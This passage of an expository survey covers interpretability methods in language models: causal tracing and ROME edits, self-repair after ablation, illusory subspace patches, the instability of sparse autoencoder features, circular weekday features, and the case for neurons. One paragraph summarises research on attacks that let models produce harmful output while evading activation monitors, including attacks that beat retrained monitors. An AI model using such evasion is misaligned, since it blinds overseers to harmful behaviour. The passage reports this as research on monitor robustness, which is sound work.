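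But they also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence of where the fact was originally stored.

### Does tracing predict where edits work?

Earlier work had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them for each fact separately. The study measured the tracing effect at each layer for 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers where that fact has a larger tracing effect.

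Edits were not more successful at layers where tracing showed a larger effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, far from the layers that editing methods usually change, but edits at the usual layers still worked.

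Taken alone, these figures are less damaging than they look, because almost every edit succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The edits achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6, and more than 96% at every tested layer except the last.

Hase and colleagues ran further tests that answer much of this worry. They tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in editing success. That left much for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which closely imitates the tracing procedure.

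"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) concludes that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, which can differ from where an edit can change the model's answer. The paper still considers tracing useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, which is on average a good place to edit.

Later work has qualified these findings without overturning them. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many facts don't show the tracing pattern, and that ROME edits carry over poorly to synonyms and to the same relation stated in reverse. An edit may therefore change an association between particular words more than it changes a fact.

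*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons to edit and reports better results on one dataset than earlier tracing-based methods. Locating facts more finely may therefore help with editing, although a better edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in those neurons.

The most favourable result for tracing comes from models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), tracing and trial edits both pointed to MLPs in the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The edits changed 500 facts at once, so the two methods agreed about facts in general. They had also agreed at that level in 2022, and disagreed only about individual facts.

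Researchers still use tracing to choose which layer to edit. *EngramEdit* (October 2026) describes it as the step that identifies the layer or motivates a fixed choice. Researchers also have a practical reason to keep focusing on facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that a fact comes with a clear unit to change, a target output and established measures of success. Much of the evidence about location therefore comes from facts, the kind of knowledge that is easiest to test. The paper leaves open whether other things a model learns are localised in the same way.

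### Parts that compensate for one another

Head B in the toy model has real counterparts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

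Later layers compensated when an earlier layer was ablated. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. This compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, so it had never run with parts missing during training.

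Only the response of the attention layers resembles a substitute taking over. Suppose a head adds 10 to a score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 7, for a net gain of 3. Without the head's 10, the MLP no longer subtracts 7, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. The ablation makes the head look unimportant even though no other part has taken over its role.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate for the removal of a single attention head on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes removing a head that favoured the right answer raised that answer's score.

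Part of the effect was simple arithmetic. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its final scores. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so everything left in it counts for more. Suppose that the right answer has a score of 15, that a head contributes 0.5 of it, and that removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The change in score is

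0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

so the head seems to matter less than half as much as it did. On the tokens where heads had their largest direct effects, rescaling made up for about 30% of the direct effect on average, which Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication.

They argue that searches for circuits can still work despite this, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will stand out even after a large reduction. But components near the cut-off may be misclassified, and where compensation is complete, as in the toy model, even an essential component can go undetected.

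Layers also counteract one another when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of successive layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The size of each correction also depended on the strength of the previous layer's output, so ablating that layer would weaken the correction too.

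This makes it harder to interpret information found at a single layer, since the next layer may remove some of it. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, and the early work on tracing facts used GPT-2 XL, so its account of layers gradually accumulating information may fit newer models less well.

Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging the same region causes only a temporary loss. The sudden change disrupts circuits further along, which recover if they have time. Someone who had seen only the first experiment might conclude that the bird can't sing without the region.

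Ablating part of a network is more like the sudden silencing, because the weights stay fixed and later layers can't relearn. It can also produce combinations of activations that no input would cause and that the model wasn't trained to handle. The closest equivalent to the permanent damage would be to delete the part, continue training, and see whether the behaviour returns. A large drop in performance after an ordinary ablation could mean that the part produced the behaviour, or only that removing it disrupted the parts that did.

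### Waking a dormant pathway

Activation patching avoids some of these problems because it inserts values from a real run. But researchers often patch only one direction within an activation, hoping to isolate a single feature, and this brings a different risk. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input, x, through three hidden units:

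H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x

output = −2 × H2 + H3

The information travels through H3. H1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. H2 is connected to the output but is dormant (zero on every input). Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, −1, 0), which combines H1 and H2.

1. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) for input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for input 5.
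2. The position along the chosen direction is H1 − H2, which is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second.
3. To move the first run from 1 to 5 along this direction alone, the patch adds 2 to H1 and subtracts 2 from H2. The activation becomes (3, −2, 1).
4. The output becomes −2 × (−2) + 1 = 5.

The output is what the researcher would expect if the direction carried the information, even though H3 never changed. H1 supplied the difference between the two inputs, and H2 supplied a route to the output that the network never normally uses. Patching H1 or H2 alone would have had no effect.

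Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Ana and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They found a direction in the layer 8 MLP where patching removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name.

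When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, which is hard to explain if the MLP carried the relevant information. They then ran the search on an MLP with random weights in the same position and found a direction with a stronger effect.

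A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 did much better. Patching it reversed the model's choice 74.8% of the time. Removing the part of the direction that the relevant later heads ignore lowered this only to 63.1%. Other tests also supported the direction, so the method can find real features. Makelov and colleagues recommend using the method at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch. They also recommend checking more than the final output.

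They also found dormant pathways for facts in GPT-2 XL, and proved that each patch of this kind has a matching weight edit of the same form as a ROME edit. This could explain why edits worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact, since an edit can create a new route to the answer without changing the old one. The proof shows that edits can work this way, but not how often they do.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They apply the same check to H3, the unit in the toy network that clearly carries the information. Patching H3 from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5. Removing the part of H3's direction that has no effect on the output lowers the result to 1.8, so the check would wrongly reject H3 too.

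They also find the evidence from real models unconvincing. The direction in the layer 8 MLP reversed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they would consider a null result. Each direction for facts was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the other answer.

The objection to the check is sound, so a drop in effect after removing the ignored portion can't identify an illusion by itself. But the whole-MLP patch and the random weights are separate evidence, and the two sides agree about the case that matters most. Wu and colleagues also find that the layer 8 MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names, while the residual stream after it does carry that information. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop the search method, is an author of both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticises.

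Earlier work had linked the position of the names to particular heads in layer 8. In their reply, Wu and colleagues could not recover the position from any single head, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20% accuracy. The information was localised to a layer and a token, but all the heads in that layer seemed to contribute.

### One behaviour, many mechanisms

Philosophers call a mental state multiply realisable if different physical states could produce it, as might be true of pain in humans and octopuses. The same idea supports a broader objection to searching for a behaviour's location in a neural network. If a model can produce the same behaviour through many internal states and pathways, finding one of them doesn't establish what the model will do when that one is blocked. On this view, breaking a network down into causes and effects can offer only limited assurance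 about safety.

Self-repair is evidence of alternative pathways. Bailey and colleagues (2024) also found evidence of alternative internal states. They developed attacks against monitors that read a model's activations, and these attacks made models produce harmful output while their activations looked harmless. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time while the monitors caught almost nothing. The researchers then retrained a monitor on the attacks so far and found a new attack that evaded it, and they repeated this more than 70 times.

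The objection is strong against claims that removing the responsible part has eliminated a dangerous behaviour, but weaker against the search for locations in general. The attackers searched for unusual activations, so their success doesn't show that ordinary prompts produce the same variety. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined, one later attention layer and some MLPs compensated, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Researchers could map such a small set of substitutes by ablating parts together.

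A behaviour can also have a location in one run even if other parts of the network could have produced it. In the toy model, head A supplies the answer, but the model can produce the answer without it. A useful claim about location would include both facts, along with the prompts and interventions that support them.

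## Are features the units the network computes with?

Most recent work that tries to locate a behaviour in a network looks for features. Interpretability researchers use the word for several kinds of object, from single neurons to dictionary entries. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues add a sense from causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the causes behind a set of observations. In that field, a feature is one of the factors that generated the data, such as the angle of the light in a photograph. Joshi and colleagues themselves use the word for any subspace of a layer's representation, and they require separate evidence that the subspace means anything.

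Three meanings of "feature" are easy to confuse. One is a property of a text, such as being written in Arabic. Another is a direction in the network along which activations shift on Arabic text. The third is a dictionary entry that becomes active on Arabic text, which is part of a tool that a researcher trained. The feature assumption is that the entry picks out the direction, the direction represents the property, and later layers compute with that direction. Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for all of them.

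### The strong feature hypothesis

Considerable evidence supports a weak version of the assumption, that networks represent some properties as directions. For example, adding a suitable direction to a chat model's activations can make it refuse requests. The strong feature hypothesis is that networks compute everything by combining such directions, and that each direction has a single meaning a person could recognise. If this were true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole model.

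Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, connect this view with the hope that researchers could check a model's safety by listing all of its features and verifying, for example, that it will never lie. They point out that this hope seems to presuppose a unique, objective way of dividing a network into features.

One reason to doubt this is that the world has no obvious set of simple properties. "Dog" might be a simple property or a grouping of greyhounds, terriers and other breeds, and nothing about dogs determines which of these a network should have a direction for. Programs also use variables that correspond to nothing in their input or output. A counter that records how many times a loop has run is essential to the program, but someone who tried to interpret it from the texts that made it high or low would probably fail unless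 they understood the loop.

A deeper objection is that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't represent in any one place, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. A chess program may choose a move because it scored slightly better than the alternatives in a search through thousands of continuations. The program stores the score, but the reason for it is spread across the whole search. A language model could similarly pursue a goal through many separate habits, in which case a complete list of its features might not include one for the goal. Even when a feature exists, finding it can leave most of the computation unexplained. For example, finding a direction for Arabic text doesn't show whether the network recognises the alphabet or the grammar.

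These arguments are about what networks could be like. A tacit goal, if a network had one, would invalidate a guarantee based on a complete list of features, but researchers could still find the features that do exist. The strong hypothesis suggests a test. If a network has one true set of features, a good method should find much the same set each time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual method is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation x, which is a list of n numbers from one place in the model, and computes

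f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It produces f, a list with one number for each of the m dictionary entries, where m is usually much larger than n. The function σ, which may be a ReLU, sets most of these numbers to zero, and an entry is active if its number is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one entry. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry's number in f, then adds the results and a fixed offset to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original activation.

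Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which S(f) is often the sum of the entries' activations and λ sets how much extra error to accept for a sparser description. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. A newer type, TopK, has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input. Some versions also add a term to revive entries that have stopped activating.

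This loss does not depend on what the model does with the activation afterwards. Researchers later work out what an entry means, typically by reading texts on which it is active.

The penalty can also merge properties that the model represents separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions of length one, so that its activation for a red square is red + square. An autoencoder could have an entry for each colour and each shape, or an entry for each combination, pointing halfway between its colour and shape directions.

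| Dictionary | Entries needed | Active for a red square | Sum of activations | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes separately | 6 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second is sparser and has the lower penalty. Training would therefore favour an entry for "red square" even if every later layer used colour and shape separately.

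A dictionary with six entries cannot hold the nine combinations. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, a dictionary needs 30 entries to list each property separately, or 1,000 to list every combination. Whether "red" appears as a feature can therefore depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

### Do different dictionaries agree?

Leask and colleagues tested whether real dictionaries contain what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and inserted entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An entry that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse added information a second time.

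Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-entry one, including an entry that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding entries like these to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions. A small dictionary leaves things out, as expected, and one might hope to fix this by making it larger.

But larger dictionaries also contained entries that looked like composites. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 entries, on the directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary. It used about four of its entries to reconstruct each direction and accounted for 55% of the variance. An entry for Albert Einstein, for example, split into components for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of an entry's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct entry out of five 73%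 of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Enlarging the dictionary therefore seems to add both missing features and composite ones, so no size is clearly right. But the evidence against the composites is not conclusive, because the second autoencoder left 45% of the variance unexplained and its splits are therefore rough. A model may also use a direction as a whole even if a researcher can divide it. If later layers retrieve facts about Einstein in particular, "Einstein" is a sensible unit for describing what they do.

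Paulo and Belrose kept the dictionary size and training data the same and changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one with an algorithm that maximizes their average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

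By this standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their entries. Dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of a dictionary's entries had no match in any of the others. Many of the unmatched entries were hard to interpret, but some were quite clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in another dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. A single run is therefore likely to miss some features that a person would recognise.

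A larger experiment produced somewhat more reassuring results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. For each entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar direction. About 52% of entries were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

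Removing a set of stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable entries are active less often. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable entries and 11% of stable ones. Stable entries more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

The individual directions of the unstable entries changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space, so even these entries were not just noise. Different pairs of axes can describe the same tabletop in a similar way. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, of which eighty had directions of their own and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly whatever the seed,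 while entries for the twenty reappeared in other runs only about a quarter of the time.

Those twenty features were real, because the experimenters had put them there, so instability alone doesn't show that there is nothing to find. The features were not identifiable, because the data and the training objective do not single out one set of directions. The same explanation may hold for GPT-2, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it covers every unstable entry. The shared region also had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, so knowing the region does little to narrow down the features inside it.

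Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder made a bigger difference. A ReLU version with a simple penalty and similar sparsity had only 0.3% unstable entries, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for TopK. Stability therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, and agreement between runs can't prove that the features are right. In the example of the coloured shapes, every run might learn "red square" even if that is the wrong feature.

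### Features with more than one dimension

A dictionary entry is a single direction, but some properties may need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) allow a feature to be a list of several numbers. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that either vary independently or are never active together. Under this definition, a place's latitude and longitude could be two separate features, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle could not, because each limits what the other can be.

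Engels and colleagues grouped autoencoder entries with similar directions and looked at the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. To test whether models use these circles, they wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. They numbered the days and assigned day a the point

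(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

They then moved the model's activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. This is good evidence that the plane encodes the day. GPT-2 had circles too but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

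It is less clear that models capable of these sums do them by rotating around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B was right every time when the answer fell in the same year, as with three months after June, but only 55% of the time when the count ran past December. Rotation would treat both cases alike, and the paper argues that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition instead. But accuracy alone can't settle the question, because Llama 3 8B got all but one of the 144 month prompts in the earlier study right, and 78 of those prompts ran past December. The difficulty may depend on the wording of the prompt or the version of the model.

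The circle may not be continuous either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, suggesting that positions between the days represented times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by moving the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

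Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days on the circle. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving the activation towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it along a direction outside the circle changed the hour by one or two. Weekdays in ordinary web text also fell into seven clusters with little between them. The days seem to be seven separate states arranged in a circle. Describing them as seven unrelated directions would leave out this arrangement, and describing them as a continuous circle would add positions that the model doesn't appear to use.

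Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise from circles to manifolds, meaning curved, low-dimensional shapes. They model each activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds. A feature with a single direction is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray. They found candidate manifolds for colour, temperature and age, among others, though they admit that the word "manifold" is "partly hope".

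An autoencoder can represent a curved shape, such as the one for temperature, in different ways. A few entries might be active together at every temperature, with their relative strengths giving the value, or separate entries might cover cold, mild and hot. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to mix the two, spreading one shape over many overlapping entries. This would explain some of the disagreement between seeds, since many different sets of short pieces can cover a curve equally well. It would also explain why changing a single entry often gives poor control, because the change can push the activation off the curve.

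Some of the evidence for continuous shapes comes from steering. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually between values, the model's outputs changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B at layer 28 changed its behaviour much more smoothly than steering at layer 2. Late layers are closer to the output, so a smooth change there may reflect a blend of two answers rather than an intermediate value of the concept. This concern applies to weekdays, which are discrete, but may well not apply to temperature.

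The method of measurement can also produce geometric patterns. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues re-examined reports that categories form many-sided shapes in a model's representation space and that broader and narrower concepts lie at right angles in a particular way. Random sets of words gave the same patterns. The original analysis had rescaled a high-dimensional space in a way that makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. A geometric pattern therefore needs a comparison with random words, and preferably an intervention like the one on the weekday circles, before it counts as evidence about the network.

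### Features of the activations and features of the model

A feature found from one layer's activations, whether curved or straight, may describe the activations without being something the model uses. Activations inherit patterns from the data, and the model may not use all of them. Suppose two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats them as unrelated numbers. An autoencoder could find features for different stretches of the curve, and these would describe the activations accurately even though nothing in the model depended on the curve.

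The network's own calculations can also leave patterns that later layers ignore. Take a layer that computes the size of a number, ignoring its sign, with two neurons:

H1 = ReLU(x), H2 = ReLU(−x)

output = H1 + H2

| Input | H1 | H2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An autoencoder trained on H1 and H2 would do best with one entry for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, because this gives a perfect reconstruction with only one entry active at a time. But the rest of the model receives only the sum of H1 and H2, which is the same for 3 and −3. It therefore uses the number's size, which has no entry in the autoencoder. The output formula makes this mismatch obvious here, but in a real MLP with thousands of neurons and many calculations in superposition, a researcher could label both entries convincingly and never notice it.

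In this example, the layer does use positive and negative parts to compute size, but it doesn't pass them on. To find out which variables matter later, a method needs information about later computation, which the activations of one layer don't contain.

This is a reason to be suspicious of activation-only methods, but it doesn't prove they fail. The features they find could still be close enough to the model's own to be a useful first step, and nobody knows how often the two differ in large models. Researchers can also check a feature by changing it and watching the output. This can expose a feature that has no effect, like the unused curve, but it can't as easily distinguish a feature the model uses from one that overlaps with it. For example, changing "red square" would affect the output of a model that uses only "red" and "square".

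Other methods use more information than a single activation. A transcoder, for instance, learns to predict a layer's output from its input with a sparse set of entries. This helps when the layer discards something. But if the layer only rotated the unused curve, a transcoder would still have to reproduce it in the output and would probably give it entries there too.

### When circuits need different features

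Even complete knowledge of what later layers read might not yield a single list of features. For example, a model could represent 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions whose dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness. The activation for "elephant" would be a particular mixture of the 50 attributes. Some circuits would look up facts about particular animals and read the elephant direction as a whole. Others would read a single attribute, as when a circuit that connects furry animals with allergies reads only furriness.

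| Circuit | Connections if the features are animals | Connections if the features are attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a fact about elephants | 1 | up to 50 |
| Responds to furriness | up to 1,000 | 1 |

Each circuit looks simple in one description and complicated in the other. Putting both sets in one dictionary doesn't solve the problem. The elephant entry alone accounts for the whole activation, and so do the attributes together, so their sum would be twice the real activation. Halving both would fix the total, but the elephant circuit would then seem to get half its input from the elephant entry and half from many attributes.

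One can object that the attributes are the real features here and "elephant" is only shorthand for a common mixture, because this model cannot distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. But a description in attributes alone would hide that some circuits respond to one particular mixture, much as a description in neurons hides directions. What counts as a feature would then depend on the circuit that reads it. No one has shown that a language model is organised like this, but it could matter in cases like the Einstein entry, which divides into attributes but might also serve as a key for looking up facts. This possibility is also one motive for parameter decomposition, which starts from the weights and would let each circuit use its own directions.

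Having several valid descriptions may instead be an advantage. People describe a car in terms of its engine or its molecules, depending on what they want to know. A researcher who finds dictionary entries for "red square" and "red circle" has learned that the model represents colour and shape, and can add up the effects of all the red entries to estimate the effect of red. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing activation space, not as a list of what the model actually uses.

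This seems right for exploring a model, and the stable half of a dictionary is a reasonable place to start. But it means giving up the feature assumption in its original form, because the researcher now chooses the units and has to show that they suit the question. It also means giving up the guarantee that made a complete list attractive. A single good entry may be enough to discover that a model represents deception, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it doesn't, because another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced one.

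## Were neurons given up too early?

Dictionaries became the field's main tool because many researchers had concluded that neurons were the wrong units. In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that this conclusion was mistaken or at least out of date. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published that October by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, made the case most boldly. Cammarata had also co-written *Zoom In*, so he was partly arguing against his own earlier views.

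One clear advantage of neurons over dictionary entries is that two people who study the same model will find the same neurons, whatever random seed they use. This stability does not necessarily make neurons meaningful units.

### Why researchers moved away from neurons

The best-known evidence against neurons was a single InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* also described the car circuit, in which a car detector seems to pass its signal to neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across a set of dog neurons, and that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now points out that they showed only one such circuit and that he never saw another. Neurons looked even less promising in the layers near the output, and the researchers could interpret almost none in the last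 layer.

Superposition explained why a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. If a network combines features only because they rarely interfere, the mixture in any one neuron is arbitrary, and knowing three of its triggers doesn't help predict the fourth. Researchers would then have to separate the features before they could study anything else, and sparse autoencoders are designed to do this.

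Two sets of scores from 2023 seemed to confirm the diagnosis in language models. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata started a project in which GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons and the team checked how well each description predicted the neuron's activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

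Some researchers kept working with neurons. Months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons directly with sparse autoencoders in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis, and built a method that traces circuits through neurons without first training a dictionary.

### The old examples, reread

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that fox faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate it, and that rounded shapes suppress it. This reading predicts responses that "cats and cars" doesn't, which counts in its favour. But photographs are full of V shapes, and a loose enough description can fit almost any collection of images. Plain drawings of a V would be a stricter test.

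On this account, the earlier mistake came partly from feature visualisation, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. The journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that InceptionV1's training data contained far more dogs than cars, so the technique tended to produce pictures of dogs even for neurons that detect something more general. Cammarata's team constrained the technique to follow the activations that real images cause, and looked at what suppresses each neuron as well as what excites it.

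The same correction changed their view of the car circuit. The "dog neurons" turned out to respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, which include many photographed dogs and some photographed cars. The superposition reading also requires a later part of the network to recover "car" from those neurons, and Cammarata reports that none does. This objection is stronger than the new labels, because without that step nothing distinguishes neurons that store "car" from neurons that respond to a property dogs and cars share.

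Cammarata blames the architecture for the hard-to-read neurons in the late layers. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections like those in a transformer. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. *Zoom In* was therefore right that those neurons were hard to read, and the dispute is about why. The comparison is unusually well controlled, but "easy to interpret" is a judgement made by someone with a hypothesis to defend.

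According to 高, Cammarata also tested how a network responds to a shortage of neurons by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and training the network again. The ten neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles. If networks respond to a shortage by packing unrelated features together, the ten neurons should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features.

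That result is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition depended on features being rare. Curves occur in many photographs, so even someone who believed in superposition might expect this layer to merge its detectors. A late layer that detects many rare objects would be a harder test. Cammarata has some evidence there too. He trained the improved network at sizes spanning a factor of 300 and found that smaller versions had, for example, one neuron for many kinds of car.

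Cammarata proposes recursive generalization to explain why so many neurons respond to several things. He suggests that during training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, even though the first and last patterns have little in common.

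A patient observer can connect almost any two topics by small steps, so a chain reconstructed from a finished network is weak evidence. The order in which the responses appear during training is better evidence, because arbitrary packing gives no reason to expect new responses to start close to old ones. Cammarata followed the least legible neurons he could find in the retrained InceptionV1 and reports that their responses spread to things close to what they already responded to. But knowing how a neuron came to respond to both "diy" and "do it yourself" doesn't reveal which of them activated it on a particular occasion.

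### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He thinks about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, including those that also have minor, related ones. About 7% do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The ReLU neurons of older networks are never negative, but many current models, including Qwen, use a design called SwiGLU, in which

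activation = SiLU(g) × u, with SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Here the gate g and u are two separate measurements of the residual stream. The neuron then multiplies a fixed direction w by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

| Gate g | u | SiLU(g) | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 | 5.7w |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 | −5.7w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.3 | −0.3w |

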